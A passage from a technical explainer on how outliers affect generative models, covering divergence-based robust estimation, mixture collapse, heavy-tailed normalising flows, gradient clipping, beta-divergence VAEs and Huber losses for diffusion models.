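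Hellinger distance has A(δ) = 2(√(1 + δ) − 1), which compresses large residuals. Reverse KL has A(δ) = log(1 + δ), which compresses them further. *Statistical Distances and Their Role in Robustness* (Markatou, Chen and colleagues, 2016) places forward KL, Hellinger distance and reverse KL in a single family of power divergences, with Hellinger halfway between the other two. Statisticians in this field often reserve the name "Kullback-Leibler" for the reverse direction and call the forward one the "likelihood disparity". The table also includes the negative exponential divergence, for which A(δ) = 2 − (2 + δ)e^(−δ).

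| Data density relative to model | δ | Forward KL | Hellinger | Reverse KL | Negative exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No data | −1 | −1 | −2 | −∞ | −0.72 |
| As predicted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 times as dense | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.39 | 1.75 |
| 100 times as dense | 99 | 99 | 18 | 4.61 | 2.00 |

The difference is very large for distant outliers. At the clean model in the running example, the outliers contribute 0.2 to the forward-KL equation for the mean but less than 10⁻²⁰ to the Hellinger equation. The Hellinger contribution is so small because the square root of the residual grows far more slowly than the model density shrinks.

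As the first row of the table shows, Hellinger gives an empty region twice the weight that likelihood does. This is a drawback in small samples, which have many empty regions. In Ghosh and Basu's simulations with Poisson data, the Hellinger estimate was noticeably less accurate than maximum likelihood when samples were small and clean, though the two were equally accurate in large samples. The negative exponential divergence has small values at both ends of the table, so it reduces the effect of outliers without exaggerating the effect of empty regions.

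The fruit-fly data show both effects. Including the male with 91 affected daughters raises the maximum-likelihood Poisson rate from 0.394 to 3.06, but the rate with the smallest Hellinger distance is 0.364 with or without him. This rate is a little below 0.394 partly because the Hellinger distance gives extra weight to the empty counts from three upwards, which favours a lower rate.

### Why the influence function misjudges Hellinger estimation

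Lindsay also showed that the influence function is a poor guide to how robust these estimators are. When the model is correct, they all have the same influence function as maximum likelihood. For the mean of a Gaussian, that function is x − μ, which is unbounded, so by the usual criterion Hellinger estimation is no more robust than the sample mean.

The influence function describes the limit as ε shrinks to zero with the outlier fixed. In that limit every residual becomes tiny, and near zero all the adjustment functions are approximately A(δ) = δ. But in the running example the residual at 20 is about ε·e²⁰⁰, which is small only if ε is well below 10⁻⁸⁷. A single bad point in any real dataset is a far larger fraction than that. At ε = 0.01, the influence function predicts a Hellinger mean of 0.2, but the actual value is practically zero.

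Basu and Lindsay (1994) demonstrated this with a simulation in *Minimum Disparity Estimation for Continuous Models*. They drew 50 samples of 50 points from N(0, 1) and estimated the mean with the variance known. They turned each sample into a density by placing a kernel (a small bell curve) on each point, and smoothed the model with the same kernel so that smoothing didn't itself create a mismatch. On clean data, maximum likelihood and Hellinger estimation were almost equally precise, with standard deviations of 0.144 for maximum likelihood and 0.146 for Hellinger at a medium level of smoothing.

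They then replaced five points in each sample with the value 3. The average maximum-likelihood estimate rose to 0.31 and the Hellinger estimate to 0.21, so the Hellinger estimate was only modestly better. When the replacement value was 7, the Hellinger estimate was practically the same as on clean data, while the maximum-likelihood estimate would have been about 0.7. The Hellinger error also depended on the amount of smoothing. With the value 3, it ranged from 0.11 with the narrowest kernel to 0.26 with the widest, since a wide kernel blurs outliers into the rest of the data.

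An estimator's local influence therefore doesn't determine its breakdown point. Lindsay proved a breakdown point of 50% for suitable members of this class, and Roy and colleagues obtained the same figure for Hellinger estimates of a centre when the contamination comes from the same family as the model. For more general parameters, their guarantee is 25%. Hellinger estimation of a Gaussian mean thus has an unbounded influence function and the highest possible breakdown point. Logistic errors with a free scale, discussed earlier, give a bounded influence on the predictions but a breakdown point of zero.

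Beran had already proposed a more informative measure, which divides the shift in the estimate at a fixed contamination level by that level. *Minimum Hellinger Distance Estimators for Complex Survey Designs* (2025) derives both this measure and the ordinary influence function for survey data.

### Latent variables and high dimensions

Many generative models contain latent variables, which are unobserved quantities such as the cluster a point came from. The standard algorithm for fitting these models by maximum likelihood is expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating the latent variables from the current parameters and updating the parameters to fit those estimates. *Divergence-Minimization for Latent-Structure Models* (Li and Vidyashankar, 2025) extends EM to the divergences that Lindsay studied.

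Their version of EM keeps the first step but replaces the log loss in the second with a chosen divergence, measured on the observed and latent variables together. This joint divergence is never below the divergence on the observed data alone, and the two are equal at the current parameters. Reducing the joint divergence therefore can't increase the divergence on the observed data, just as an ordinary EM step can't reduce the likelihood. Choosing forward KL gives ordinary EM. When the model is correct and the number of clusters is known, the other choices have the same large-sample precision as maximum likelihood.

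Li and Vidyashankar's theorem gives the same influence function as maximum likelihood, which is unbounded for Gaussian clusters, although their abstract mentions bounded influence functions. Their guarantee against breakdown requires a bounded adjustment function, such as that of the negative exponential divergence. For Hellinger, they also require that the contaminating density nowhere exceed a fixed multiple of the model density. Distant outliers badly violate this condition, so the theorem doesn't extend Lindsay's 50% result to mixtures. In experiments on mixtures and image segmentation, however, both the Hellinger and negative exponential versions remained stable under contamination.

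Hellinger distance and reverse KL also require the density of the data, which the analyst has to estimate if the data are continuous. This is a larger obstacle for modern generative models, because the estimate needs far more data as the number of dimensions grows, and even a small image has thousands. Li and Vidyashankar give the usual rate at which the estimate's error shrinks as the sample grows. At that rate, halving the error for a moderately smooth density takes about 6 times as much data in one dimension, 128 times as much in ten, and more than 10¹⁵ times as much in a hundred.

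Adversarial training offers a way around this. Wang and Tan train a second function, h, to estimate the log ratio of data density to model density. For reverse KL, h maximises

1 − E_p[e^(−h(x))] − E_{p_θ}[h(x)]

whose largest possible value is the reverse KL itself. Both expectations are averages over samples, so neither density has to be known. Wang and Tan tested the method on 2,000 points in ten dimensions, with 5% or 10% of them in an outlying cluster. The reverse-KL version came closer to the clean distribution than the six existing methods in the comparison. But a simple h only approximates the divergence, and the search for the model's parameters is still non-convex.

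Forward KL can be optimised without a density estimate or a second function, because its only model-dependent term is the average of −log p_θ(x) over the training points. Of the four divergences compared above, it is the only one with this property. *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions* (2020) describes it as the only such divergence overall, but the density power divergence, which discounts improbable points, can also be computed from the training points and the model alone.

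## Mixtures and flows: stretching to cover outliers or giving them a region of their own

The single Gaussian in the running example had to stretch because it has only one peak. A model that can form a second peak can instead leave the clean region almost unchanged and put a small, separate region of density on the outliers.

Given enough data, a sufficiently flexible model fit by maximum likelihood converges to the contaminated density, (1 − ε)p₀ + εq. Around the clean data, q contributes almost nothing, so the model's density there is about 1 − ε times the clean density. This raises each clean point's loss by about −log(1 − ε), or 0.01 nats at ε = 0.01. Stretching raises a clean point's loss by about 0.41 nats on average, roughly 40 times as much.

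The table gives the losses in nats for the running example.

| Model | Average, clean points | Average, outliers | Average, all points | Loss at x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, N(0, 1) | 1.42 | 201 | 3.42 | 13.4 |
| Stretched Gaussian, N(0.2, 4.96) | 1.82 | 41 | 2.22 | 4.0 |
| Two-peaked mixture | 1.43 | 6.0 | 1.47 | 13.4 |

Like the clean model and unlike the stretched Gaussian, the mixture gives a high loss to a value of 5, which belongs to neither cluster. Giving the outliers their own component protects the model of the clean data, but it also makes the bad values probable. The mixture's loss at 20 is only 5.5, about the same as for a clean value three standard deviations from the centre, and about 1% of the samples it generates are outliers.

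### A component that collapses onto one point

A Gaussian mixture is a weighted sum of Gaussian components, each with its own mean and width. If one component's mean sits exactly on a training point and its width σ shrinks towards zero, its density at that point, 1/(σ√(2π)), grows without limit. The other components still cover the remaining points, whose log-likelihoods stay finite, so the total log-likelihood goes to infinity and no best fit exists. *A data driven equivariant approach to constrained Gaussian mixture modeling* (2016) traces this observation to Kiefer and Wolfowitz in 1956 and Day in 1969. In several dimensions, the likelihood also diverges if a component passes through a training point and its width shrinks to zero in just one direction.

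A mixture component can collapse onto any training point, but it does so much more easily onto an outlier. Suppose there are 10,000 points and a main component N(0, 1), and we add a second component with a weight of 1/10,000. Giving it that weight lowers the total log-likelihood of the other points by about 1 nat. If the new component is centered on an ordinary point at 0, it makes up for this loss only when its width is below about 0.00006. Centered on an outlier at 20, it gains about 190 nats even with a width of 1.

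Expectation-maximisation (EM) can speed up a collapse once it begins. At each step, EM sets a component's variance to the average squared distance from its mean, weighting each point by the share of it that the component accounts for. Five standard deviations from its mean, a component's density is about four millionths of its peak, so a component centred on an isolated point gives its neighbours almost no weight, and its next variance is smaller still. The 2016 paper cites a proof by Biernacki and Chrétien that when EM comes close to a collapsed solution, it is attracted to it and diverges extremely fast. The paper also warns of spurious local maxima, where a component with a tiny variance and a tiny weight gives a high but finite likelihood and a useless fit.

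In simulations for *Inference for Multivariate Normal Mixtures* (2008), EM sometimes ended at a collapsed solution. For two-component mixtures in two dimensions, this happened more often when the means were further apart. Adding a suitable penalty to the likelihood ruled out collapse. A simpler safeguard is to set a lower limit on every component's width, as *Robust Mixture Regressions and EM Algorithms via the Log-Truncated Likelihood* (2026) still does. The limit is somewhat arbitrary because a width of 0.01 means something different in metres and in millimetres. Hennig (2004), in *Breakdown points for maximum likelihood estimators of location-scale mixtures*, discusses limiting the ratio between the widths instead, which doesn't depend on the units but is harder to compute.

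### How an outlier takes over a component

A lower limit on width keeps the likelihood finite, but an outlier can still take over a component. EM divides each point among the components in shares that depend on relative densities and always add up to one, so some component must account for the outlier even if all of them give it a negligible density.

For example, suppose a mixture has two equally weighted components, N(0, 1) and N(5, 1), each fitted to 25 points, and we add a point at 20. The density there is about e⁻²⁰⁰ under the first component and e⁻¹¹³ under the second, so EM assigns virtually all of the point's weight to the second component. The next update moves that component's mean from 5 to about 5.6 and triples its standard deviation. After further updates, it may remain stretched over both its old cluster and the outlier, or it may cover only the outlier while the first component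 covers both clusters.

Hennig worked out which solution has the highest likelihood for 50 points arranged in this way. Once the added point lies beyond about 15.2, the best two-component fit merges the original clusters into one component and gives the other to the outlier. Heavier tails postpone the takeover. With Student's t components it happens at about 800 for ν = 3 and at about 3.8 million for ν = 1. Adding a uniform "noise" component, which covers the range of the data, raises the distance to about 35 million. (All these figures depend on the lower limit for the width, which Hennig set at 0.025.)

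None of the three methods fully prevents outliers from taking over a component. Merging the two clusters lowers the log-likelihood by a fixed amount, while keeping the outlier in a shared component lowers it by an amount that grows without limit as the outlier moves away, though more slowly under Student's t. Hennig proved that when the number of components is fixed at s, any smaller number r of sufficiently extreme points can take over r components. In a single t distribution, by contrast, a gross outlier has almost no effect on the estimated centre.

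The result changes if the analyst chooses the number of components from the data. A common method is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which subtracts a penalty for each parameter from the log-likelihood. In one dimension an extra component has three parameters, so it must improve the log-likelihood by 1.5·log n, or 5.9 nats for 51 points. A separate component for a distant outlier easily does this, so BIC adds one and the original two stay intact. In Hennig's example, it would take more than 650,000 gross outliers to break the fit. But just 13 points spaced evenly between 1.8 and 3.2, in the gap between the clusters, caused the BIC fit to merge them.

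For an analyst who interprets components as real groups, the extra component is itself an error. Li and Vidyashankar point out that a single extreme observation can favour a spurious component, and that setting a minimum weight for each component doesn't help, because it doesn't limit how much one observation contributes to the fit.

*Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model* (2026) describes a similar effect in sequences. A hidden Markov model assigns each reading to an unobserved state, and the infinite version can add new states as it processes the data. It tends to assign large outliers to a new or little-used state, even when each state's predictive distribution is a Student's t. A state with few readings has a predictive distribution with heavier tails, and for a large enough outlier, the distribution with the heaviest tail always gives the highest density.

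### Normalising flows

A normalising flow has no separate components, only an invertible network f that turns a latent vector z into a data point x = f(z). The latent vector comes from a simple base distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The density of x follows from the change-of-variables formula:

log p(x) = log p_Z(z) + log |det ∂z/∂x|, where z = f⁻¹(x)

The determinant measures how much the inverse map expands or compresses volume near x. With a Gaussian base in D dimensions, the loss is

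−log p(x) = ½‖z‖² + (D/2) log 2π − log |det ∂z/∂x|

An outlier's loss therefore contains half its squared distance from the centre of the latent space. Training can reduce this term by changing the map to place the outlier closer to the centre. But a map that squeezes a wide region of data into a small region of latent space has a small determinant, which raises the last term.

In one dimension, a fully flexible flow matches each percentile of the data to the same percentile of the base. In the running example, it maps the clean 99% to latent values below 2.33 and the outliers to values above it, with the middle of the outlier cluster at 2.58. The latent penalty there is only 3.3 nats, compared with 200 under the clean model. However, f must be almost vertical at 2.33 to cross the empty gap between the clusters. If f can stretch distances by a factor of at most 100, the gap from 5 to 15 takes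 up a latent interval of width 0.1, and about one sample in 400 falls inside it. A real flow may therefore combine the two responses, giving the outliers their own region but also producing a few implausible samples in the gap.

Very distant outliers are harder for a flow to cover. Jaini and colleagues proved that if a map f stretches distances by at most a factor L, it turns a light-tailed base into another light-tailed distribution, a theorem restated in *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows* (Hickling and Prangle, 2024). Many popular flows limit stretching in this way. In these flows, a point at a large distance d from the centre of the data has a latent distance of at least about d/L, so its penalty still grows with d².

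Neural spline flows can't move distant points, because they reshape the data only inside a chosen interval and use the identity map outside it. *Lévy-Flow Models* (Drissi, 2026) shows that in one dimension, the model's density outside the interval is exactly the base density, whatever the flow's parameters. An outlier 20 standard deviations out therefore has a loss of about 201 nats under a Gaussian base, but its gradient with respect to those parameters is zero, so it has no direct influence on the fitted map. In practice, the outlier still affects the mean and standard deviation that analysts use to rescale the data beforehand, and in several dimensions its extreme coordinate is an input to the networks that transform the others.

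### Replacing the Gaussian base

In 2020, Alexanderson and Henter proposed replacing the Gaussian base with a multivariate Student's t, and called the result a Studentising flow. The network and the maximum-likelihood objective stay the same. With ν degrees of freedom, the latent penalty becomes

½(ν + D) log(1 + ‖z‖²/ν)

which grows with the logarithm of distance. They mostly used ν = 50, which in one dimension is hard to distinguish from a Gaussian. In high dimensions the difference is large, because the formula compares ν with the squared length of the whole vector. A 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288 values, so a typical latent vector has a length of about 111. At that length, the gradients of the two penalties with respect to z are equal. For a vector ten times as long, the Gaussian gradient grows to about 1,109, while the Student's t gradient falls to about 11.

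They tested training stability with Glow, an image flow, on the CelebA dataset of celebrity faces. With a Gaussian base and no gradient clipping, training was stable at a learning rate of 0.0001 but failed to converge at 0.0005 and above. Either clipping the gradient's length at 100 or switching to the t base with ν = 50 allowed training at 0.001, and both gave better likelihoods on unseen faces than the Gaussian run at 0.0001. The dataset contained no planted outliers, so these results are evidence that occasional badly fitting images or batches can destabilise training, but they don't measure the harm from contamination.

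### Gradient clipping

Clipping each example's gradient to a maximum length c prevents any single example from contributing more than c to an update. In the running example, with the variance fixed at 1 and c = 1, training would settle at a mean of about 0.015 instead of 0.2. Here the shift in the optimum is an improvement, because the mean of the clean data is 0.

When the data are clean but skewed, the same shift is an error. Suppose waiting times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one minute, and we estimate the mean by minimising half the squared error. Training without clipping converges to 1 minute. Clipping with c = 1 lowers the estimate to about 0.84 minutes, because it shrinks the gradients from long waits but not those from short ones.

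In *Revisiting Gradient Clipping*, Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023) proved that this error is unavoidable in general. If σ is the standard deviation of the gradients across examples and c is the clipping threshold, clipped training can stop at a point where the true gradient still has a length of order σ or σ²/c, whichever is smaller. Smaller training steps don't remove the error. A larger threshold reduces it but gives outliers more influence.

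If the gradient noise is symmetric, clipping doesn't move the optimum, but it can still make the estimate less precise. In *Clipped or Unclipped?*, Suvorikova, Gladin and colleagues (2026) studied training that averages its successive estimates. They found that every fixed threshold increases the long-run variance in a simple one-parameter problem with Gaussian noise. Their formula gives an increase of about 11% at a threshold of one standard deviation.

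They also trained a click predictor on 12.4 million logged recommendations, some with very large weights to correct for how rarely the logging system displayed those items. They chose a clipping threshold at one run length and kept it fixed. At that length, an upper estimate of the error (its 95th percentile across runs) was 37% lower with clipping than without, but after 33.6 million steps it was 89% higher. Clipping reduced the noise early on, but it also shifted the optimum, which mattered more in a long run. The large gradients came from valid data, and limiting influence does the most harm in that case. Koloskova and colleagues also note that under-represented classes tend to produce larger gradients, so clipping affects them more.

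A heavy-tailed base limits each example's influence separately. Most neural-network training instead clips the gradient of a whole batch, which protects less well against outliers. At 1% contamination, about 72% of batches of 128 examples contain at least one outlier. If an outlier's gradient is much larger than the others, it still determines the direction of the clipped gradient, and clipping shrinks the clean examples' contribution too.

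### Digits contaminated with photographs

Alexanderson and Henter also tested the effect of contamination directly. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, as clean data and greyscale photographs from CIFAR-10 as outliers. They trained flows on clean data and on data with 1% photographs, then tested each flow on both kinds of data. They used gradient clipping only for the Gaussian flows.

The table shows their test losses. The last column is calculated from the rounded figures, so each value could be off by about 1. For the Gaussian flow trained on clean digits, for example, the value is (1.63 − 0.99 × 1.16)/0.01 ≈ 48.

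| Base | Training data | Clean test | Test with 1% photographs | Implied loss per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Clean | 1.16 | 1.63 | 48 |
| Gaussian | 1% photographs | 1.17 | 1.21 | 5 |
| Student's t, ν = 50 | Clean | 1.13 | 1.26 | 14 |
| Student's t, ν = 50 | 1% photographs | 1.14 | 1.19 | 6 |

Training on contaminated data hardly changed the Gaussian flow's loss on digits, but it cut the loss on a photograph from about 48 to about 5. The flow seems much more likely to have given photographs a region of their own than to have stretched to cover them. A few hundred photographs among some 56,000 training images were enough to make the flow assign unseen photographs a far higher density.

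The test can't show whether absorbing the outliers raised the loss by as little as the theoretical 0.01 nats per image. The losses are probably in bits per pixel, the usual unit for such flows, in which case a rise of 0.01 is about 5 nats per image. Because the losses are rounded, the true rise could be anywhere between zero and twice that.

The t base helped most when the photographs appeared only in the test data, reducing their implied loss from 48 to 14. When the training data included photographs, the two bases performed almost equally well. Much of the benefit in this experiment therefore came from penalizing unfamiliar test images less, and there was little distortion of the digit model for the t base to prevent. The same pattern appeared with human-motion recordings that contained no known extreme values. A Gaussian flow's loss on unseen recordings rose steeply during training while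 its generated motion kept looking better, and the t base removed most of that rise.

### When heavy tails make training harder

Hickling and Prangle object that a heavy-tailed base exposes the flow's neural networks to extreme inputs, which the networks handle badly. They demonstrated this with a simple regression task in which each input was a list of numbers from a t distribution with ν degrees of freedom. The output was one of those numbers plus noise with a variance of 1, so the best possible mean squared error was 1. With 100 inputs and ReLU activations, the median error over five trials was 1.15 at ν = 30, 1.60 at ν = 2 and 336 at ν = 1.

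Their remedy is to keep the Gaussian base and add heavy tails in the last layer of the generator. For a latent value z, this layer computes

R(z) = μ + σ · sign(z) · (P(z)^(−λ) − 1)/λ

where P(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian value lies further from zero than z, and λ controls how heavy the tail is (the layer can use a different λ on each side). With μ = 0 and σ = λ = 1, it turns a value of 2 into 21 and a value of 3 into 369. During training, the flow runs in reverse, so a data value of 369 reaches the rest of the network as a harmless 3.

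They compared the designs on synthetic data with t-distributed coordinates. At ν = 30, all the flows performed about equally well. With 50 dimensions and ν = 1, the standard Gaussian flow failed to converge in at least one of ten runs. The better of two flows with a t base had a test loss of 2.62 per dimension, compared with 2.54 for the new design. At ν = 0.5, the losses were 5.22 and 3.68. The new design also performed slightly better on daily returns for 100 to 300 American shares, and it did best when they estimated the tail parameters first and kept them fixed.

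The objection applies mainly to very heavy tails. Alexanderson and Henter's ν = 50 gives lighter tails than the lightest-tailed case in these tests, where the extreme inputs did little harm. Hickling and Prangle also had a different aim. They wanted to reproduce genuine extremes, and a flow that does this well will also reproduce errors that look like extremes. Their layer has a limitation on clean data too, because it always produces heavy tails and can only approximate Gaussian ones.

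More recent work suggests that the base's shape matters as well as its tail weight. Drissi fitted spline flows to daily returns of the S&P 500 share index from 2000 to 2025. A Student's t base with ν fixed at 3 gave little improvement in likelihood over a Gaussian base. The variance gamma and normal-inverse Gaussian bases, which can be asymmetric and have tails between those of the Gaussian and Student's t, did better. The flow with the normal-inverse Gaussian base underestimated the average loss on the worst days by 1.6%, compared with 10.4% for the Gaussian. Drissi kept the base parameters fixed, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of tail weight from that of asymmetry.

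Fassina, Cardoso and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing Score-based generative models for Heavy-tailed Distributions*, give a theoretical reason to match the tails. They bound the KL divergence from the data to a flow fitted by maximum likelihood. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound's finite-sample term is proportional to D/√n, where n is the number of training points and D now measures how extreme the log ratio of data density to model density can become. D is larger when the data have heavier tails than the model, so the same guarantee requires more data. If the data have power-law tails and the flow has a Gaussian base with limited stretching, the log ratio grows with the square of distance and D is infinite, so the bound gives no guarantee at any sample size. With a Student's t base, the log ratio grows only with the logarithm of distance, and D can be finite.

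## Variational autoencoders and diffusion models: outliers under a squared-error loss

Unlike normalising flows, variational autoencoders and diffusion models train on a bound on the likelihood. This bound usually contains a squared error, which comes from a Gaussian of fixed width, so an image the model fits badly affects the network much as a distant point affects the mean of a fitted Gaussian.

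### The reconstruction error of an autoencoder

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has two networks. The encoder turns an image x into a distribution over short codes z, and the decoder turns a code back into an image x̂. Suppose the decoder's output is a Gaussian centred on x̂ with variance σ² at each of D pixels. The loss for one image is then the average, over codes from the encoder, of

‖x − x̂‖²/(2σ²) + (D/2) log(2πσ²) + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

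Here q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution and p(z) is a standard Gaussian. The last term, the regulariser, penalises codes far from the centre of the code space.

For example, take greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels with values from 0 to 1, and set σ = 1. If the decoder is typically wrong by 0.1 per pixel on a clean digit and by 0.5 on a corrupted one, the squared-error terms are 3.9 and 98 nats. The gradient with respect to the reconstruction is (x̂ − x)/σ², which has a length of 2.8 for the clean digit and 14 for the corrupted one. Backpropagation uses this vector to compute the gradients for the encoder and decoder weights. At 10% contamination, the corrupted images account for about 74% of the squared error.

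A flexible VAE can reduce this loss by giving the corrupted images their own region of the code space. Moving a code five standard deviations from the centre adds 12.5 nats to the regulariser, but the first term falls by 94 nats if the decoder then reconstructs the corrupted image as accurately as a digit. A VAE with too little capacity for this has to compromise between digits and corrupted images. *Novelty Detection via Robust Variational Autoencoding* (2020) reports that VAE-based detectors of unusual data perform poorly after training on corrupted data.

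### When the decoder learns its own variance

If σ² is a single learned number, its best value is the mean squared error over all pixels and images. In the example, 10% contamination raises this value from 0.01 to 0.034, just as outliers widen a single fitted Gaussian.

A decoder can also output a separate variance for every pixel of every image. The loss for a pixel with error r is then r²/(2σ²) + log σ, plus a constant. It is smallest when σ = |r|, where it equals ½ + log|r|, plus the same constant. This minimum grows with the logarithm of the error, as the loss under a Student's t distribution does, and its gradient shrinks as the error grows.

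Dai, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Hidden Talents of the Variational Autoencoder*, analysed this case for a decoder whose mean is a linear function of the code plus a constant. They set a lower limit on the variances, which rules out the kind of collapse that occurs in Gaussian mixtures. The best fits then correspond to splitting the data matrix X into L + S so as to minimise

n · rank(L) + (number of non-zero entries in S)

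where n is the number of images. L holds the regular structure and S holds the outliers, a decomposition that statisticians call robust principal component analysis. Without the flexible variance, the same kind of model reduces to a form of ordinary principal component analysis, which uses squared error.

The formula also shows that flexible variances protect against scattered errors better than against repeated ones. With 60,000 images of 784 pixels, storing one completely wrong image in S increases its value by at most 784, while adding a dimension to L increases it by 60,000. Storing a few such images in S as outliers therefore gives the lower value. But once there are 77 copies of the same wrong image, adding a dimension gives the lower value, and the model learns the error as part of the regular structure.

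### Changing the reconstruction term

Akrami, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Variational Autoencoder*, left the variance fixed and changed the loss. They replaced the KL divergence behind the reconstruction term with the density power divergence, also called the beta-divergence, and kept the regulariser. For a Gaussian decoder, the new reconstruction loss is

−((β + 1)/β) · [(2πσ²)^(−βD/2) · exp(−β‖x − x̂‖²/(2σ²)) − 1]

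Its gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by a weight proportional to exp(−β‖x − x̂‖²/(2σ²)). The weight falls as the error grows, and it approaches 1 for every image as β approaches zero.

For black-and-white images, the decoder gives each pixel a probability of being white, and the corresponding weight is the whole image's probability raised to the power β. At β = 0.01, an image with a log loss of 100 nats has a weight of 0.37, and one with 500 nats has 0.007.

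In their first experiment, Akrami and colleagues replaced 10% of the MNIST handwritten digits with random noise. The ordinary VAE learned to reproduce the noise images, which strongly disturbed the arrangement of the digits in its two-dimensional code space. The robust version, with β = 0.005, reconstructed noise images as digit-like shapes and left the arrangement of the digits nearly unchanged.

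They then used handwritten letters as outliers among digits, and other fashion items as outliers among shoes. In both cases the robust VAE separated outliers from normal images better than the ordinary one, and the gap grew with the share of outliers. On the digits, the best β was about 0.01 when outliers were common. Larger values made the results worse at every contamination level because the model also rejected normal digits.

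The largest reported difference came from brain scans. The researchers trained on scans from 107 people, with simulated lesions or missing rows in 10% of the data, and tested on 12 others. They scored each pixel by its reconstruction error and measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random abnormal pixel scores higher than a random normal one. The AUC was 0.85 for the robust VAE and 0.20 for the ordinary one. Guessing would give 0.5, so the ordinary VAE must have reconstructed the abnormal pixels more accurately than most normal ones. The simulated lesions were smooth bright blobs, which may have been easier to reproduce than real tissue. For a separate set of scans with real stroke lesions, the researchers compared the results visually, and the test set had three people.

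*Robust Variational Autoencoder for Tabular Data with β Divergence* (Akrami, Aydore and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to tables that mix numbers and categories. It applies the beta-divergence to each column separately, so an outlying value loses influence without reducing the weight of the rest of its row. The image version weights each image as a whole.

They tested it on three sets of network-traffic records, in which the anomalies were cyberattacks. The ordinary VAE's AUC fell markedly with only 1% contamination, while the robust version's stayed roughly level as contamination increased. However, they chose the β that gave the highest AUC on held-out data, which requires knowing which of those records are attacks, so this method wouldn't work for someone with an unlabelled, contaminated dataset. For images, Akrami and colleagues had suggested choosing β by feeding noise images to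 the trained model and checking by eye whether the reconstructions resemble its ordinary samples.

The beta-divergence is unrelated to the similarly named beta-VAE, which multiplies the regulariser by a constant β and leaves the reconstruction loss unchanged. A beta-VAE gives every training image the same weight, however badly the model fits it. An ordinary VAE corresponds to β = 1 in a beta-VAE and to β = 0 in the beta-divergence. The names are easy to confuse because researchers use both methods to find anomalies; *Identification of rare cortical folding patterns using unsupervised deep learning*, for example, uses a beta-VAE to look for unusual brain folds.

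The two can still have similar effects. With σ = 1 and 10% contamination, the best β for the Gaussian version on the fashion images was 0.0007. If the pixels ran from 0 to 1, as is usual, even the worst possible reconstruction would get only 24% less weight than a perfect one. But the factor (2πσ²)^(−βD/2) would shrink the reconstruction term by about 40% for every image, making the regulariser relatively stronger. Some of the benefit in that experiment may therefore have come from stronger regularisation.

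### From KL divergence to denoising error

A diffusion model adds Gaussian noise to a training image x₀ over many steps, often 1,000, and trains a network to reverse them. After t steps, the noisy image is

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · η

where η is standard Gaussian noise and a_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0. *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021) describes this as a kind of VAE. The noising process is the encoder, which has nothing to learn, and the noisy images are the codes.

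Given both x₀ and x_t, the slightly cleaner image x_{t−1} has a known Gaussian distribution. The network sees only x_t and provides a Gaussian with its own mean. When the two Gaussians have the same covariance, the KL divergence between them depends only on the squared distance between their means. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, rewrote that distance as an error in predicting the noise:

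m_t = w_t ‖η − η̂‖², where w_t = b_t / (2(1 − b_t)(1 − a_t))

Here η̂ is the network's prediction and b_t is the variance of the noise added at step t. This version also uses b_t as the variance of the reverse step. With the paper's noise schedule, w_t falls from about 0.27 at the second step to about 0.01 by the hundredth.

They got their best images by dropping w_t and minimising the plain squared error, a simplified loss. They measured image quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the means and covariances of features that a fixed classifier extracts from real and generated images; lower is better. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the FID was 13.51 with the full bound and 3.17 with the simplified loss, but the likelihood was slightly worse with the simplified loss. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) still presents the simplified loss as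 the commonly used objective. Both losses give every training image the same weight at a given step.

### A corrupted image in diffusion training

The prediction target η is ordinary Gaussian noise whatever the image looks like, so an outlier can't produce an extreme target. Its loss comes from the network's failure to separate the noise from an unfamiliar image. If x̂₀ is the clean image that the network's prediction implies, then

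‖η − η̂‖² = (a_t/(1 − a_t)) · ‖x₀ − x̂₀‖²

The denoising error is therefore a reconstruction error multiplied by the signal-to-noise ratio.

Suppose a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 3,072 values between −1 and 1, contains black and white specks in 5% of them. A network trained on clean photographs might remove the specks along with the noise. The implied image would then differ from the training image by about 1 at each of 154 values, so the squared reconstruction error would be about 154. The squared denoising error is this error multiplied by the signal-to-noise ratio. In the schedule that Ho and colleagues used, the ratio is 8.7 at step 100 and 0.085 at step 500, so the same mistake adds about 1,340 at step 100 but only 13 at step 500. The gradient at low noise therefore pushes the network to leave specks in place, and a network that does so will also generate them.

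Photographs of the wrong subject have more effect at high noise, where the model determines the overall content of an image. In the running example, when a_t has fallen to 0.0025, the two noisy clusters are only one standard deviation apart, and a noisy value of 3 has an 11% chance of having come from the outliers. Squared error trains the network to predict the average noise over both possibilities, so its prediction shifts slightly towards the outlier cluster. With enough capacity and data, the finished model gives the outliers their own region, as a flexible mixture or flow would.

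### The Huber loss, and a cost of replacing squared error

This averaging is also why diffusion models use squared error. The average noise given x_t is proportional to the data score, which is the gradient of the noisy data's log density with respect to the image, and the sampler needs this score to remove noise correctly. *Improving Diffusion Models's Data-Corruption Resistance using Scheduled Pseudo-Huber Loss* (Khrapov, Popov and colleagues, 2024) points out that squared error is essential for this equivalence. Absolute error would make the network predict medians instead of averages. A robust loss can therefore make the data score wrong even when the training data are clean, much as gradient clipping can shift an optimum.

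The Huber loss is a compromise between squared and absolute error. For an error r and a threshold δ, it is

- ½r² if |r| ≤ δ
- δ(|r| − ½δ) if |r| > δ

With δ = 1, the Huber loss for an error of 10 is 9.5 instead of 50, and the gradient is 1 instead of 10. Large errors keep a constant influence, whereas under the beta-divergence their influence eventually falls to zero.

Khrapov and colleagues used a smooth version of the Huber loss, δ²(√(1 + r²/δ²) − 1), and varied δ with the noise level. At high noise δ was small, which limited the influence of off-topic images. At low noise δ rose to 1, which brought the loss closer to squared error, to preserve fine detail. The reverse schedule gave the worst results.

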